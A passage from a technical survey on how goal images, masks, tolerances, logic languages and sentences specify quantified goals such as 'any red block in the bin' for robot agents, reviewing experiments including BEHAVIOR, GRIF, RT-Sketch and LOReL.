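With a mask and a tolerance, one photograph can express "at least one red block in the bin". The user photographs both red blocks in the bin, uses a mask to ignore the blue block and the drawer, and allows one mismatch. The agent then accepts every state with at most one red block outside the bin, which gives exactly the 30 correct states. This is the only one of the three instructions from the start that an ordinary closeness test can express exactly.

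The method also works for larger numbers. Suppose there are n red blocks and the photograph shows all of them in the bin. Allowing up to n − k mismatches with the photograph expresses "at least k red blocks in the bin". Requiring at least n − k mismatches instead expresses "at most k red blocks in the bin".

The goal image is the same in every case, so the quantifier has to come from the number of mismatches and the instruction to approach or avoid the image.

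### Why "exactly one" fails

No choice of picture, weights and tolerance expresses "exactly one red block in the bin". Take any picture, and leave the blue block and the drawer as it shows them, so that only the red blocks add to the distance. Suppose red block 1 adds a to the distance when it is in the bin and a′ when it is on the table, and red block 2 adds b and b′. Four states then have these distances:

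| Red 1 | Red 2 | Distance | Exactly one in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| bin | bin | a + b | false |
| table | table | a′ + b′ | false |
| bin | table | a + b′ | true |
| table | bin | a′ + b | true |

The distances of the two false states add up to a + a′ + b + b′, as do those of the two true states. An agent that accepts close states needs both true distances to be at most ε, so their total is at most 2ε. It also needs both false distances to be above ε, so the same total is more than 2ε, a contradiction. An agent that stays away from the goal image runs into the same contradiction in reverse, because both true distances must be at least some minimum and both false distances must be below it.

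Masks don't help, since the proof already allows weights of zero. The proof does assume that each attribute adds to the distance separately, which a learned encoder doesn't guarantee. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed a closely related limit, that a single-layer neural network can't compute "one or the other but not both".

One remedy is to set both a lower and an upper limit on the number of mismatches. An agent that accepts only states with exactly one mismatch from the masked photograph of both red blocks in the bin gets the right 24 states. Rewarding closeness to the nearest of several masked pictures also works, but it takes four pictures because each has to specify where both red blocks are. With n red blocks, it takes n × 2^(n−1) pictures. That is 5,120 for ten blocks, compared with ten pictures for "at least one" and one for "all".

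### Is one witness enough?

In practice, this limitation doesn't matter whenever the robot can reach the pictured state and the user doesn't mind how much work it does on the way. A robot that copies a good photograph has then put a red block in the bin, which is all the user asked for.

The extra work is easy to calculate. Suppose the robot starts in a random state and can change any one attribute in one move. Each block is in the wrong place with probability 2/3 and the drawer is in the wrong position with probability 1/2, so copying a fixed picture takes 3 × 2/3 + 1/2 = 2.5 moves on average. "Any red block in the bin" is already true in 30 of the 54 states and one move away in the other 24, so it takes 24/54, or about 0.44 moves. The same calculation for a room with ten blocks, five of them red, gives a larger gap:

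| Goal | Three blocks, two red | Ten blocks, five red |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a fixed picture exactly | 2.5 moves | 7.17 moves |
| Put red block 1 in the bin (masked picture) | 0.67 moves | 0.67 moves |
| Put any red block in the bin | 0.44 moves | 0.13 moves |

Most of the saving comes from the mask, at least in the smaller room. But additional red blocks make the instruction easier to satisfy without making either kind of picture easier to match.

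Funkquist and colleagues make choosing the witness part of the agent's task. In one example, a robot on a grid has to visit any cell of a given color, so the number of steps it needs is the distance to the nearest such cell. Their system trains a neural network on small problems to predict how many steps a goal will take. To replace "some object" with a specific one, the system tries every candidate and keeps the one with the fewest predicted steps. If the goal mentions several unnamed objects, it fills them in one at a time.

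Funkquist and colleagues measure the quality of a choice of objects by dividing the lowest cost of reaching the goal with those objects by the lowest cost of reaching the original goal. The best choice scores 1, and worse choices score higher. A user who supplies a photograph makes this choice before the robot sees the scene, so the score can be very high if the nearest red block is not the one in the photograph.

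Leaving the choice to the agent can require a lot of computation, however. Funkquist and colleagues mention a tower of six blocks that alternates between blue and red. The standard method lists every way of filling the six positions, up to 10^6 combinations when ten blocks are available. Even checking whether a goal with "some" is true of a given scene can be as hard as coloring a map so that no two neighbors share a color. A photograph saves the agent this search because someone has already found objects that satisfy the goal.

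That someone is usually the user, who may not know of a witness. For example, a user can ask for a molecule with certain properties without being able to draw one.

### Ten blocks instead of three

"Any red block in the bin" needs no rewording when the robot moves to the room with ten blocks. It is true in 102,546 of that room's 118,098 states, and the test is still whether there is a red block in the bin.

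The photograph from the smaller room shows three blocks, so no arrangement with ten blocks in view can match it. An agent that minimizes the difference between its camera view and the photograph might do best by shutting the extra seven blocks in the drawer, where the camera can't see them.

Masks don't carry over to the larger room either. In the small world, a masked photograph that fixes two red blocks expresses "all red blocks in the bin". In the larger room, the same photograph would let the agent leave the other three red blocks on the table. The rule covers all five because it refers to them by color instead of listing them.

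### This bed or any bed

Robot navigation researchers build the difference between a witness and a quantified goal into their definitions. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) describes a task in which an agent in an unfamiliar building must find an instance of a category, such as "chair". *FOM-Nav* (2025) uses a typical scoring rule. The agent succeeds if, in at most 500 steps, it stops within 1 meter of any object in the category, with that object visible from there.

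*Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) replaces the word with a photograph. Given a picture of a bed, the agent has to find that specific bed, and stopping at any other is a failure. In a house with four beds, this leaves one acceptable destination instead of the four that the word allows. The photograph also doesn't specify whether the agent should go to the bed or to where the photo was taken, so the task's designers had to set a rule.

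The agent can be right to look for a specific bed. Someone who left their glasses beside one bed needs the agent to find that bed, and a category name can't identify it, though a sufficiently detailed description can. In *Personalized Instance-based Navigation Toward User-Specific Objects in Realistic Environments* (2024), the target is a particular object, such as "a yellow backpack with red straps", among others of the same category. The agent receives either written descriptions of the object or pictures of it on a plain background. The plain background works as a mask, removing the object's location but keeping its appearance.

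Language can therefore state both kinds of goal, "any bed" and "this bed". Designers could decide that a photograph of a bed means "any bed", but then users would have no photograph that meant "this bed".

### Learning what "any" means

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built an agent called IMAGINE that learns goals such as "grasp any blue thing" and "grow any plant". It moves around a flat simulated world in which each scene has three objects, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cacti and sofas. After each attempt, a programmed companion describes what happened in simple sentences. The agent uses these to learn a test of success:

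1. One network encodes the goal sentence and converts it into weights between 0 and 1 for the features that describe an object, such as its color and type.
2. A second network applies the weights to each object separately and gives the object a score between 0 and 1.
3. A third network acts as a logical "or". It returns 1 if at least one object scores above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The first step produces a mask from the sentence, so the user doesn't have to draw one. The last step supplies the quantifier "some", so a goal with "all" or "exactly one" would need a different last step.

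The agent also invents goals by swapping words between sentences it knows. For example, if it has heard "grasp red lion", "grow red lion" and "grasp green tree", it can set itself the goal "grow green tree". The companion never described a plant growing. At first, the agent brought plants food and water equally often, because both work for animals. Its test of success had generalized well enough to reward only water, and once the agent began to practise growing plants, it brought water more often.

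On instructions the companion had never used, the agent succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for a version that didn't invent goals. When the policy processed the whole scene instead of one object at a time, success fell to 15%. Processing objects separately therefore mattered for acting on the goals as well as for testing them.

IMAGINE receives each object's type, position, color and size instead of camera images. Colas and colleagues point out that the same networks could handle scenes with varying numbers of objects, but every scene in their experiments had three.

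### A language for household chores

Other researchers write quantified goals in a formal language. Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, present a benchmark of 100 simulated household activities, chosen from a survey of how Americans spend their time. They define each activity's goal as a set of acceptable states, which they describe with predicates such as "inside", "on top of", "cooked" and "stained". The language has "and", "or" and "not", along with several quantifiers:

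- "forall" requires a condition to hold for every object in a category.
- "exists" requires it to hold for at least one.
- "for_n" requires it to hold for at least n.
- "for_pairs" requires it to hold for a one-to-one pairing of two categories that uses up at least one of them.

"Exactly one red block in the bin" can then be written as "at least one, and not at least two".

To score an attempt, the system expands the goal into a list of options for the objects in the current scene. Each option is a set of simple conditions that would together complete the activity. The score Q is the largest fraction of conditions that the agent has met in any one option:

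Q = max over options of (conditions met in the option) / (conditions in the option)

This is very similar to rewarding the nearest of several masked pictures, but the system writes the list of options itself. The conditions can also be negative, which keeps the list short. "Exactly one" of ten red blocks needs ten options, each with one block in the bin and the other nine not in it, compared with 5,120 masked pictures for the same instruction.

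Some goals have a long list of acceptable outcomes. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) gives the example of putting apples into jars, one in each. Two apples can go into two jars in two ways, and ten apples can go into ten jars in more than 3.6 million ways. A photograph of the finished job shows only one of these arrangements.

The goals don't depend on the scene. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of tidying toys into a box, where one short "forall" statement covers a room with 1 toy or 100. People with no training in logic wrote the goals by fitting together blocks on a screen. Each activity has two definitions because people differ about what counts as completing it.

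A well-stated goal doesn't make the activity easy. In 2021, a standard learning algorithm scored Q = 0 on the 12 simplest activities, meaning it met no conditions in any of them. When the agent could choose ready-made actions such as "grasp" and "place inside", it made partial progress on one activity. It finished two activities consistently only when it also had full knowledge of the state and the simulator skipped the physics.

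A further test shows that a goal can transfer to a new scene even when the agent's skill doesn't. On a simple task with the single condition "on top of", an agent scored 1.0 when the objects always started in the same places. With the same condition, its score fell to 0.825 when the starting positions varied and to 0.46 when the objects themselves varied too.

### Goals as logic programs

Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal (2024), in *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, let users write goals as short logic programs that can count. For example, a face of a Rubik's cube is uniform if the number of pieces showing its color is 9, and the cube is solved if the number of uniform faces is 6. An earlier version of their system had to be retrained for each new goal.

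The new system trains on partial goals. It makes random moves from a starting position, records the final position, and deletes a random selection of its details. The remaining details form a goal that the final position satisfies, much as in hindsight relabelling but with a random mask. A network learns to estimate how many moves separate any position from any such goal.

When the user supplies a program, a separate solver finds a partial goal that satisfies it, and a search guided by the network looks for a path to that goal. If the search fails, the solver finds another partial goal. The network does not take the program as input, so the user can write a new program without retraining the network.

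Agostinelli and colleagues tested the system on a goal that requires a cross on all six faces, each in the color of the face's center piece. A solved cube is one of many states that satisfy this goal. Reaching the crosses took 13.11 moves on average, while reaching the solved cube took 24.41. A user who asked for crosses by supplying a picture of a solved cube would therefore get a solution nearly twice as long.

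In this case a mask would have been enough to avoid the extra moves. The solver's first partial goal always worked, so the system was pursuing a single masked picture that left the corner pieces free. Other patterns needed alternative partial goals. For one that required a cup shape on each of four faces, the system tried an average of 42.5 partial goals before it found one it could reach. The solver has no information about how far away each partial goal is, so the system can spend a long time on poor candidates. Its searches for the cup pattern took about six minutes on average, compared with two seconds for the crosses.

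The system also handled goals in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. From every starting position tested, it found a way to make all the boxes immovable. It arranged the boxes into one larger box from 88% of the positions and put them at the four corners around the player from 77%. The positions where it failed at both arrangements didn't have enough room for either.

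The method had trouble with negation. If the user asks for a white cross with no yellow stickers on that face, the solver may return a position that matches the partial goal of a white cross but still has yellow on the face. The system then gives the solver a more detailed partial goal that includes the first one, and repeats this until the position satisfies the whole program.

### Rules in everyday instructions

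A formal language with quantifiers is useful only if people want to give quantified instructions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, asked 50 students to watch videos of a simulated robot completing 15 tasks. The students didn't see the original instructions. They had to infer what the robot's user wanted and write how they would ask another person for the same thing, which produced 750 instructions.

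Some tasks required several moves that one rule could describe, such as "put all the black objects in the bin". Of the instructions for these tasks, 57% referred to the objects as a set, 12% described each move separately, and the rest listed the objects under a shared verb. 58% stated the outcome rather than the action. When no single rule fitted the moves, 63% of the instructions described them one by one.

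The study also found that such rules fit 42 of the 120 tasks in RoboLab, the benchmark that supplied the videos. This partly answers the objection that nobody would ask for most of the 2^54 properties in the small world, since people do use rules about sets when the task allows it.

The evidence is stronger for "all" than for other quantifiers. Most of Xu and Wu's example rules cover every object of some kind, and a masked photograph can often express such rules in a fixed scene. Xu and Wu don't report how often people used "any" or "exactly one". Each student saw only one successful outcome of each task, so the study can't show whether students who wrote the same rule would agree about a room with different objects.

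Current robots do worse with the instructions people prefer. On tasks with several moves, the robot model π0.5 succeeded 23.5% of the time when the instruction named every object and described every move, and 13.1% of the time when the instruction was about the set. The second figure excludes 6 of the 56 tasks. Xu and Wu saw the same pattern in two other models. The rule is in the instruction, but the robot often fails to work out which moves follow from it.

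### Separate objects and reliable predicates

Every system here that tests a quantified goal has to divide the scene into separate objects and decide whether each predicate is true of each one. An agent with a goal image doesn't need to do either. A simulator can look up both the objects and the predicate values. Srivastava and colleagues list these among the requirements for running their benchmark.

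With a real camera, software has to recover the same information from images. Xu and Wu describe a system that does this for videos. One network finds objects from a text description, a second follows them from frame to frame, and a third estimates depth. The system uses the results to work out relations such as "on", "inside" and "near". It keeps a change only if it lasts for several frames, because the tracking is sometimes briefly wrong.

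Small detection errors matter more when a goal covers many objects. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time about whether a given block is in the bin, and its errors are independent. If all ten red blocks are in the bin, it will confirm "all red blocks in the bin" only 60% of the time (0.95^10). If none are, it will wrongly report "any red block in the bin" 40% of the time.

Even perfect measurements don't settle where a predicate begins to apply. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), the successor to the 2021 benchmark, explains that a slightly cracked window could count as open and complete an activity, although most people wouldn't call it open. Liquids cause a different problem, because "some" assumes that things can be told apart. If a robot fills a glass with juice from two cartons, the condition "some orange juice fills the glass" is false, since neither carton's juice fills it alone.

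## Whether another way of reading the picture removes the limit

A photograph gets a goal set only through a reading, the fixed rule that turns a goal image into a test of success. Each proof so far assumes a particular kind of reading. One could therefore object that the limit is only a result of design choices, because if matching by closeness can't express "nothing on the table", the designer can choose a reading that can.

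The objection is right about single goals. For any picture and any property, some reading makes the picture express exactly that property, including one that involves "or", "not" or "any". An engineer could decide, for example, that a photograph of an empty table means "drawer closed or empty". It is harder to say whether one reading can serve for many instructions and, if not, how the agent finds out which reading to use.

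### One picture with several uses

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a picture of a boxer in a particular stance. People could use it to show someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood in a particular place. Wittgenstein compares the picture to a chemical radical, a group of atoms that occurs in many compounds.

On road signs, convention determines how a picture is used. A red bar across a left-turn arrow forbids the turn. In much of Europe, a bicycle inside a red ring means that cyclists may not enter, while the same bicycle on a blue disc marks a path for them. Drivers have to learn what the bar, ring and disc mean, because the arrow and the bicycle alone don't show what is allowed or forbidden.

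A goal image can have several uses too. Under the ordinary reading, the photograph of an open drawer with all three blocks inside means that the agent should fill the drawer and leave it open. But if the agent is told to stay far enough from the pictured state, with the drawer's position weighted most heavily when measuring distance, the same photograph expresses "drawer closed or empty".

### Building the property into the encoder

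An engineer can also change the reading by changing the encoder. Suppose an encoder outputs 1 if the table is empty and 0 otherwise. It maps all 16 states with nothing on the table to 1, so a photograph of any of them expresses "nothing on the table" exactly, with no tolerance needed.

However, the 54 photographs now give only two goal sets, "nothing on the table" and "something on the table", so a two-way switch could replace them. Nearly all the information about the goal comes from the engineer who chose the question. A user who wants a red block in the bin needs a different encoder.

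An encoder could give three yes-or-no answers, one for each of the instructions from the start. The photograph with every block in the bin and the drawer closed gets three yeses. As a goal at zero tolerance, it requires all three instructions to hold together, which is true in 7 states. A user who wants only "any red block in the bin" has to tell the agent to ignore the other two answers. The user is then choosing a mask over named properties, which amounts to choosing an instruction from a list.

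Classical planning has a similar trick for planners that accept only conjunctions of facts as goals. To express "drawer closed or empty", an engineer adds a fact, "done", and two actions that make it true, one available only when the drawer is closed and the other only when it is empty. The goal is now the single fact "done", and every successful plan ends with one of these two actions.

In a room with a camera, the new fact could be whether a lamp is lit. If sensors switch the lamp on whenever the drawer is closed or empty, a photograph of the lit lamp, with everything else masked, expresses the instruction. However, the "or" is implemented in the wiring, and the next instruction will need new wiring.

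### How many goals one reading covers

No single reading of the goal picture lets a robot follow every possible instruction, because under any one reading the 54 photographs express at most 54 of the 2^54 properties. With the encoder fixed, letting the user set the tolerance raises the maximum only to 2,863. Letting the user set both a lower and an upper limit on the distance raises it to about 80,000.

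Choosing one of 54 photographs conveys log₂ 54, or about 5.75 bits, while specifying one of 2^54 properties takes 54 bits. The choice of reading would have to supply the other 48.25. Most of those properties are useless, so this overstates the practical problem, but expressing even 1,000 useful instructions with 54 photographs would require at least 19 readings.

Someone must therefore send the agent a second message that selects the reading, and in the examples above that message contains the "or" or the "not". The table shows which goals a single picture can express exactly under each of six kinds of reading. Distance is a weighted count of the attributes that differ, and a weight can be zero.

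| Goal | Exact copy | Masked copy | Within a distance | Beyond a distance | Between two distances | Encoder for one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red block 1 in the bin and drawer closed | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Any red block in the bin | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Drawer closed or empty | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nothing on the table | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
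| Exactly one red block in the bin | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Both red blocks in the same place | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| *Needed besides the picture* | *nothing* | *a mask* | *weights and a maximum* | *weights and a minimum* | *weights and both limits* | *the question* |

No reading based on which attributes match the picture can express the goal "both red blocks in the same place." Suppose the photograph shows both red blocks in the bin. Moving both to the drawer keeps them together, while moving one to the drawer and the other to the table separates them. Both scenes differ from the photograph in the same two attributes, the blocks' locations, so the agent has to accept both or reject both. Any other photograph has the same problem, because there are always two scenes, one with the blocks together and one with them apart, that differ from it in the same attributes. The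 agent needs an encoder that compares the blocks with each other.

### Learning the reading from language

An encoder trained on pictures together with people's descriptions of them might keep the details that people mention and discard the rest. An engineer might then not have to choose a reading by hand.

Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, trained an encoder of this kind. Their system, GRIF, learned from about 7,000 robot recordings with written instructions and 47,000 without. It works as follows:

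1. One network encodes two images together, the scene at the start of a recording and the scene at the end. Another network encodes the instruction.
2. Training pulls the two encodings together if they belong to the same recording and pushes them apart if they don't.
3. A single policy learns to imitate the recorded movements from either encoding, so recordings without instructions are useful too.

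GRIF encodes a pair of images because instructions usually describe a change, such as moving a pan to the left, rather than the whole final scene. *Goal representations for instruction following*, a blog post about the system (He and Myers, 2023), explains that the encodings can therefore leave out most of the information in the images. At first, however, the encodings often captured the kitchen scene but not the task, so the researchers took up to half of the mismatched examples from the same scene.

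In the small world, a "before" picture can replace a hand-drawn mask. Suppose the agent requires every attribute that changed between the two pictures to have its new value and leaves the others free. If red block 1 moves from the table to the bin and nothing else changes, the pair expresses "red block 1 in the bin". The 54 × 54 = 2,916 possible pairs give exactly the 192 goal sets that masks can express.

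Reading the goal as only what changes between a "before" picture and the goal image improves on copying the whole scene, but it is unreliable when the "before" picture is the robot's current view. Suppose the user wants red block 1 in the bin and the drawer closed, and the block is already in the bin. Only the drawer differs between the two pictures, so the agent is free to take the block out again. The agent could instead preserve every attribute that is the same in both pictures, but then it would again be copying the entire goal image.

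GRIF learns its own rule for reading the pictures, which could in principle go beyond masks. If people always describe moving red block 1 into the bin as "put a red block in the bin", the encoder could learn to give that pair of start and goal pictures the same encoding as a pair in which red block 2 moves. Both pairs would then express "any red block in the bin". But the first pair also fits "put red block 1 in the bin" and "put a block in the bin". The trained encoder gives each pair only one encoding, which depends on how the people who labelled the recordings usually talk, so a user who means something else by the same pictures has to say so in words.

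In tests on a real robot, GRIF did significantly better than every other method on 8 of 15 instructions and about as well as the next best on the rest. A policy trained only on the labelled recordings completed none of the 15. These results show that goal images are valuable training data for a robot that takes instructions in words. But users in these tests gave the robot sentences, so the results don't show that a goal image can replace the words. Each instruction also named one object and one destination, as in "put the knife on the purple cloth", so the tests provide little evidence about alternatives or quantifiers.

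*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, TRA, that also aligns the encoding of each scene with those of later scenes in the same recording. This helped the robot carry out several steps in a row, with either kind of goal. One instruction, "put all food items in the bowl", contains a quantifier, but the robot received it as a sentence. TRA encodes a goal image without a "before" picture, so a photograph of the full bowl would have to show by itself that the rule was about food and not about those particular items.

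### What similarity scores can represent

Even when goals are sentences, an encoder may not be able to represent every distinction expressed in them. CLIP and similar models encode each image and each sentence as one vector and score a match by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that if such encodings represent the basic content of images correctly, they can't also correctly represent negation, the positions of objects, or which object has which attribute.

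Their requirements are strict. For instance, the negation of a sentence has to be less similar to that sentence than to any other. An agent that tests for one property needs much less, so the argument doesn't rule out a good encoder for "nothing on the table". Kang and colleagues respond by changing how the encodings are read. They keep CLIP's separate encodings for every word and image patch, compare each word with each patch, and train a small network to score the resulting grid. This supports the objection, since it gets more information from the same encodings.

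*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) proposes a different way to read captions such as "a dog but not on grass". A language model splits the caption into an affirmed part and a negated part. CLIP encodes each part separately, and the method defines a region of encodings that lie close to the first and far from the second. In searches for photographs matching negated captions, the right photograph was in the method's top five results 55.1% of the time, compared with 47.9% for ordinary CLIP. CLIP scored 54.8% on captions without negation, so the method closed the gap between the two kinds of caption.

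The paper also argues that no single point can represent "not a cat", but its proof omits negative cut-offs. Under the stay-away reading, a direction pointing away from "cat" can separate the two groups if every picture that isn't of a cat scores above, say, −0.2 and every cat picture scores below it. SpaceVLM also scores images against a single direction, at the center of its region. Its improvement therefore comes from handling the two parts of the caption differently, which requires a language model to find the "not".

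A mathematical limit applies to any fixed encoder that ranks items by multiplying encodings in this way. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a search engine returns the k highest-scoring documents, the length of the encoding limits how many different sets of k documents queries can retrieve. With one number per document, for example, a query can retrieve only the k documents with the largest numbers or the k with the smallest. Longer encodings allow more sets, but the paper reports that even state-of-the-art models failed on very simple queries designed to test the limit. The limit holds even if a query can be any list of numbers, and a goal image is more restricted because its encoding has to come from a scene.

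### Drawing a new picture for every scene

A robot could keep the instruction in words and generate a new goal image from it each time. The user then doesn't need to photograph anything, and the image can suit the scene in front of the robot.

*Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system of this type. One policy took a three-word instruction and the encoded camera view and produced the encoding of an imagined next scene. Another policy, trained with the imagined-goals method of Nair and colleagues, moved a simulated arm to achieve that scene. The first policy's reward increased as the objects got closer to their target positions. Each instruction therefore already had one target arrangement, so the system didn't have to choose among several.

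Today's image editors can draw much more detailed goals. Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, present a system called SGE-Goal that draws them in three steps:

1. Existing vision models find the object named in the instruction and mark where it is now.
2. An image model predicts a second mask that shows where the object should end up.
3. Another image model draws the goal image from the current view, the instruction and both masks. During training, it is penalized for changing anything outside the masks.

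The researchers tested the pictures by giving them to existing robot policies in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop. With one policy, SGE-Goal's pictures led to a 73.1% success rate on single steps, almost the same as with real images of the finished task (73.6%). Pictures from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image led to 63.3%. For five steps in a row, the rates were 30.9% with SGE-Goal and 4.4% with Gemini. Leaving out the second mask reduced single-step success to 60.1%. Gemini did slightly better on another simulated benchmark, with 12.5% against 10.4% for the best version of SGE-Goal.

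Success depended mostly on whether the picture showed the right object in the right final state, and hardly at all on how realistic it looked. For this purpose, a good goal image accurately shows one outcome that satisfies the goal, with few unrequested changes.

A perfect generator would remove much of the extra work caused by using a single witness. For "any red block in the bin" in the small world, a generator that always drew the nearest acceptable scene would cut the average from 2.5 moves to 0.44. It would leave the blue block and the drawer as they were, and if a red block was already in the bin, it would draw the current scene.

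The picture still wouldn't express the instruction. Suppose everything starts on the table, and the generator draws red block 1 in the bin with the rest unchanged. It could draw the same picture for "red block 1 in the bin" and "any red block in the bin". If block 1 then turns out to be stuck, an agent with only the picture can't tell whether red block 2 would do. The system can recover by drawing another picture, but only if it has kept the instruction.

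Chatterjee and colleagues also trained a policy that could take a picture, an instruction or both. With the picture alone, its success rate varied by 20.0 percentage points across nine image generators. With the instruction added, the success rate varied by only 4.0 points and was higher with every generator. They conclude that the policy largely ignored the picture when it had a correct instruction. They tested only one such policy, which had learned to act on instructions alone, and another might rely on both the picture and the instruction.

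### Judging success from a generated picture

The difference between a witness and a goal set is clearest when a system judges finished work. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic judge for robots in simulated kitchens and compares it with human judgments of 6,500 attempts at 65 kinds of action. A vision-language model first writes the conditions for success from the instruction and the starting scene. An image generator then draws a possible finished scene, which the model uses to make the conditions more precise. Finally, the model checks the conditions against camera images from the end of the attempt, without seeing the drawing again.

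Lyu and colleagues also tried showing the drawing to the model during the final check. This gives four versions of the judge:

| Drawing used to write the conditions | Drawing shown at the final check | Agreement with humans | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 87.89% | 18.01% | 7.81% |
| no | yes | 83.26% | 13.95% | 18.77% |
| yes | no | 96.83% | 5.84% | 1.22% |
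| yes | yes | 90.42% | 13.26% | 6.91% |

The drawing was very helpful for writing the conditions because it showed details that the instruction left out, such as where an object should rest and what should support it. But it did harm at the final check. When the judge did not have the more precise conditions, seeing the drawing made it accept fewer failures but reject more than twice as many successes. This would be expected if the judge treated the outcome in the drawing as the only acceptable one.

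Both kinds of error increased with the more precise conditions, so a narrow standard can't be the whole explanation. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the drawing also distracts the model from the real images, and generated pictures can contain mistakes that a photograph wouldn't. Written conditions can be unreliable too. The simulator's fixed checks matched human judgments on only 69.09% of attempts, partly because they tested only part of each task.

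*VerifLM* (Chen, Chen and Chou, 2026) divides the work similarly when a robot has to place one object precisely relative to another, such as a plate in a stand. An image editor draws the finished arrangement, and the system estimates the plate's position and angle from the drawing. This estimate is only the starting point for a search. A vision-language model then selects which directions and rotations need the widest search, and writes a test that can list required and forbidden contacts and how far the object may shift as it settles.

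The system tries many nearby placements in a physics simulator and keeps those that pass the test. If it has no exact models of the objects, it repeats the test in 27 simulated worlds that differ in the objects' sizes, weights and friction, and prefers placements that pass in more of them. The system had the highest success rate on eight of nine tasks. The written test defines the goal set here, and it can accept placements that the drawing doesn't show and reject the one shown.

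## Experiments that compare goal images with other ways of stating a goal

A robot's success rate depends on more than how its user states the goal. When a robot does better with a sentence than with a goal image, there are three possible reasons:

- The image may be unable to state what the user wants. A photograph of red block 1 in the bin doesn't show that red block 2 would also do.
- The encoder may lose part of what the goal states. CLIP, for example, barely distinguishes "a dog" from "no dog".
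- The policy may not have learned to act on the goal, however clear it is.

Better encoders and more training can fix the last two problems, but they can't add information that the goal image doesn't contain. Experiments that compare kinds of goal usually report a single success rate, which combines the effects of all three problems.

### The cost of copying the whole scene

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, built LOReL to let people state goals in sentences instead of images. (Suraj Nair is not the Nair who led the work on imagined goals.) A simulated arm made random movements in 50,000 short episodes at a table with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. A program labelled each episode with whatever had changed, such as "move the black mug left". A network then learned to classify whether the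 change from the first image to a later one completed a given instruction. The robot chose its actions with the same kind of search as the world-model planners, but used the network's score instead of the distance from a goal image.

For comparison, the researchers kept the same planner and prediction model but scored each predicted image by its distance from a goal image. They trained three copies of LOReL and ran each for 100 trials on each of six tasks, including closing the drawer and pushing the black mug to the right. LOReL succeeded 56% of the time. With pixel distance, the robot did about as well as one that moved at random, because it matched the position of the arm in the goal image and left the objects alone. LPIPS, a distance designed to reflect how similar two images look to people, worked better, but its success rate was still about 30 percentage points lower than LOReL's.

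The goal images specified more than the tasks required. A trial with a mug or the drawer counted as a success if the object moved at least 2 cm in the right direction, but the image fixed the position of everything on the table. Every task concerned only one object, so a mask that hid the arm and the other objects might have reduced the difference in performance considerably. The comparison also favored language because LOReL's network had learned from 50,000 labelled episodes at the same table, and neither image distance had any such training.

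Nair and colleagues point out that when a desk has several markers, a single goal image can show only one way of grasping "any marker". They came close to testing this on a real robot with the task "reach the marker", which counted as done if the gripper came within an inch of any marker in a drawer. Their method, LOReL, succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. They didn't try goal images there, so there is no comparison for the one task where it might have mattered that any marker would do.

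In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) compared goal photographs with sentences and hand-drawn sketches on a real robot at a kitchen counter. They trained one policy for each kind of goal on the same set of about 80,000 demonstrations. Drawing that many sketches by hand was impractical, so they drew 500 and trained a network to turn the final frames of the other demonstrations into sketches. They tested each of six skills, such as moving one object near another and opening a drawer, in 15 scenes.

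The three policies did about equally well on most skills, but the one given photographs often kept moving objects after it had finished the task. It picked them up and put them down again to match the photograph more exactly, and sometimes knocked them off the counter or undid its own work. This happened in 7% to 40% of its trials, depending on the skill, compared with 0% to 13% for sketches and 0% to 6% for sentences. This is a physical version of the problem in the small world, where the reward keeps rising after the robot has done what the user wanted.

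The difference grew when the researchers added five to nine irrelevant objects to the counter. The policy given photographs then retried excessively in 67% of trials, compared with 13% for the policy given sketches. The average placement error was 7.95 pixels with photographs and 4.78 pixels with sketches.

A sketch can work as a mask if the robot treats anything missing from it as unimportant. In the small world, such sketches would give the same 192 goal sets as masked photographs. But a bare table in the sketch would then mean that the user doesn't care what is on it, so the sketch couldn't express "nothing on the table".

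However, the sketch policy trained on a random mixture of line drawings, colored drawings, edge-detected images and photographs as goals, while the photograph policy trained only on photographs. Some of the sketch policy's tolerance for clutter may therefore come from more varied training, and the experiment can't show how much.

### When the goal stays the same and the success rate changes

The most controlled of these comparisons is a master's thesis from RWTH Aachen. Hamm (2026), in *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, gave several kinds of goal to the same type of learner. It learns to score how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. In training, the correct answers are later moments from the same recording, and the wrong answers are moments from other recordings. The robot is a simulated arm with a drawer, a small block and a large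 cylinder, and its camera view always passes through CLIP. The goal takes one of four forms:

- An encoded image is CLIP's encoding of a picture of the finished scene.
- An encoded sentence is CLIP's encoding of a description, such as "block on drawer, drawer open".
- A predicate vector lists 9 to 12 facts about the scene, with a 1 for each true fact and a 0 for each false one.
- A position grid has 700 cells, three of which mark where the block, the cylinder and the drawer handle should be.

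For reference, Hamm also ran an earlier published method that learns from raw goal images without CLIP. These are the success rates when the robot received one goal for the whole task:

| Task | Raw image | Encoded image | Encoded sentence | Predicate vector | Position grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 100% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Put the block on top of the drawer | 60% | 45% | 38% | 8% | 20% |
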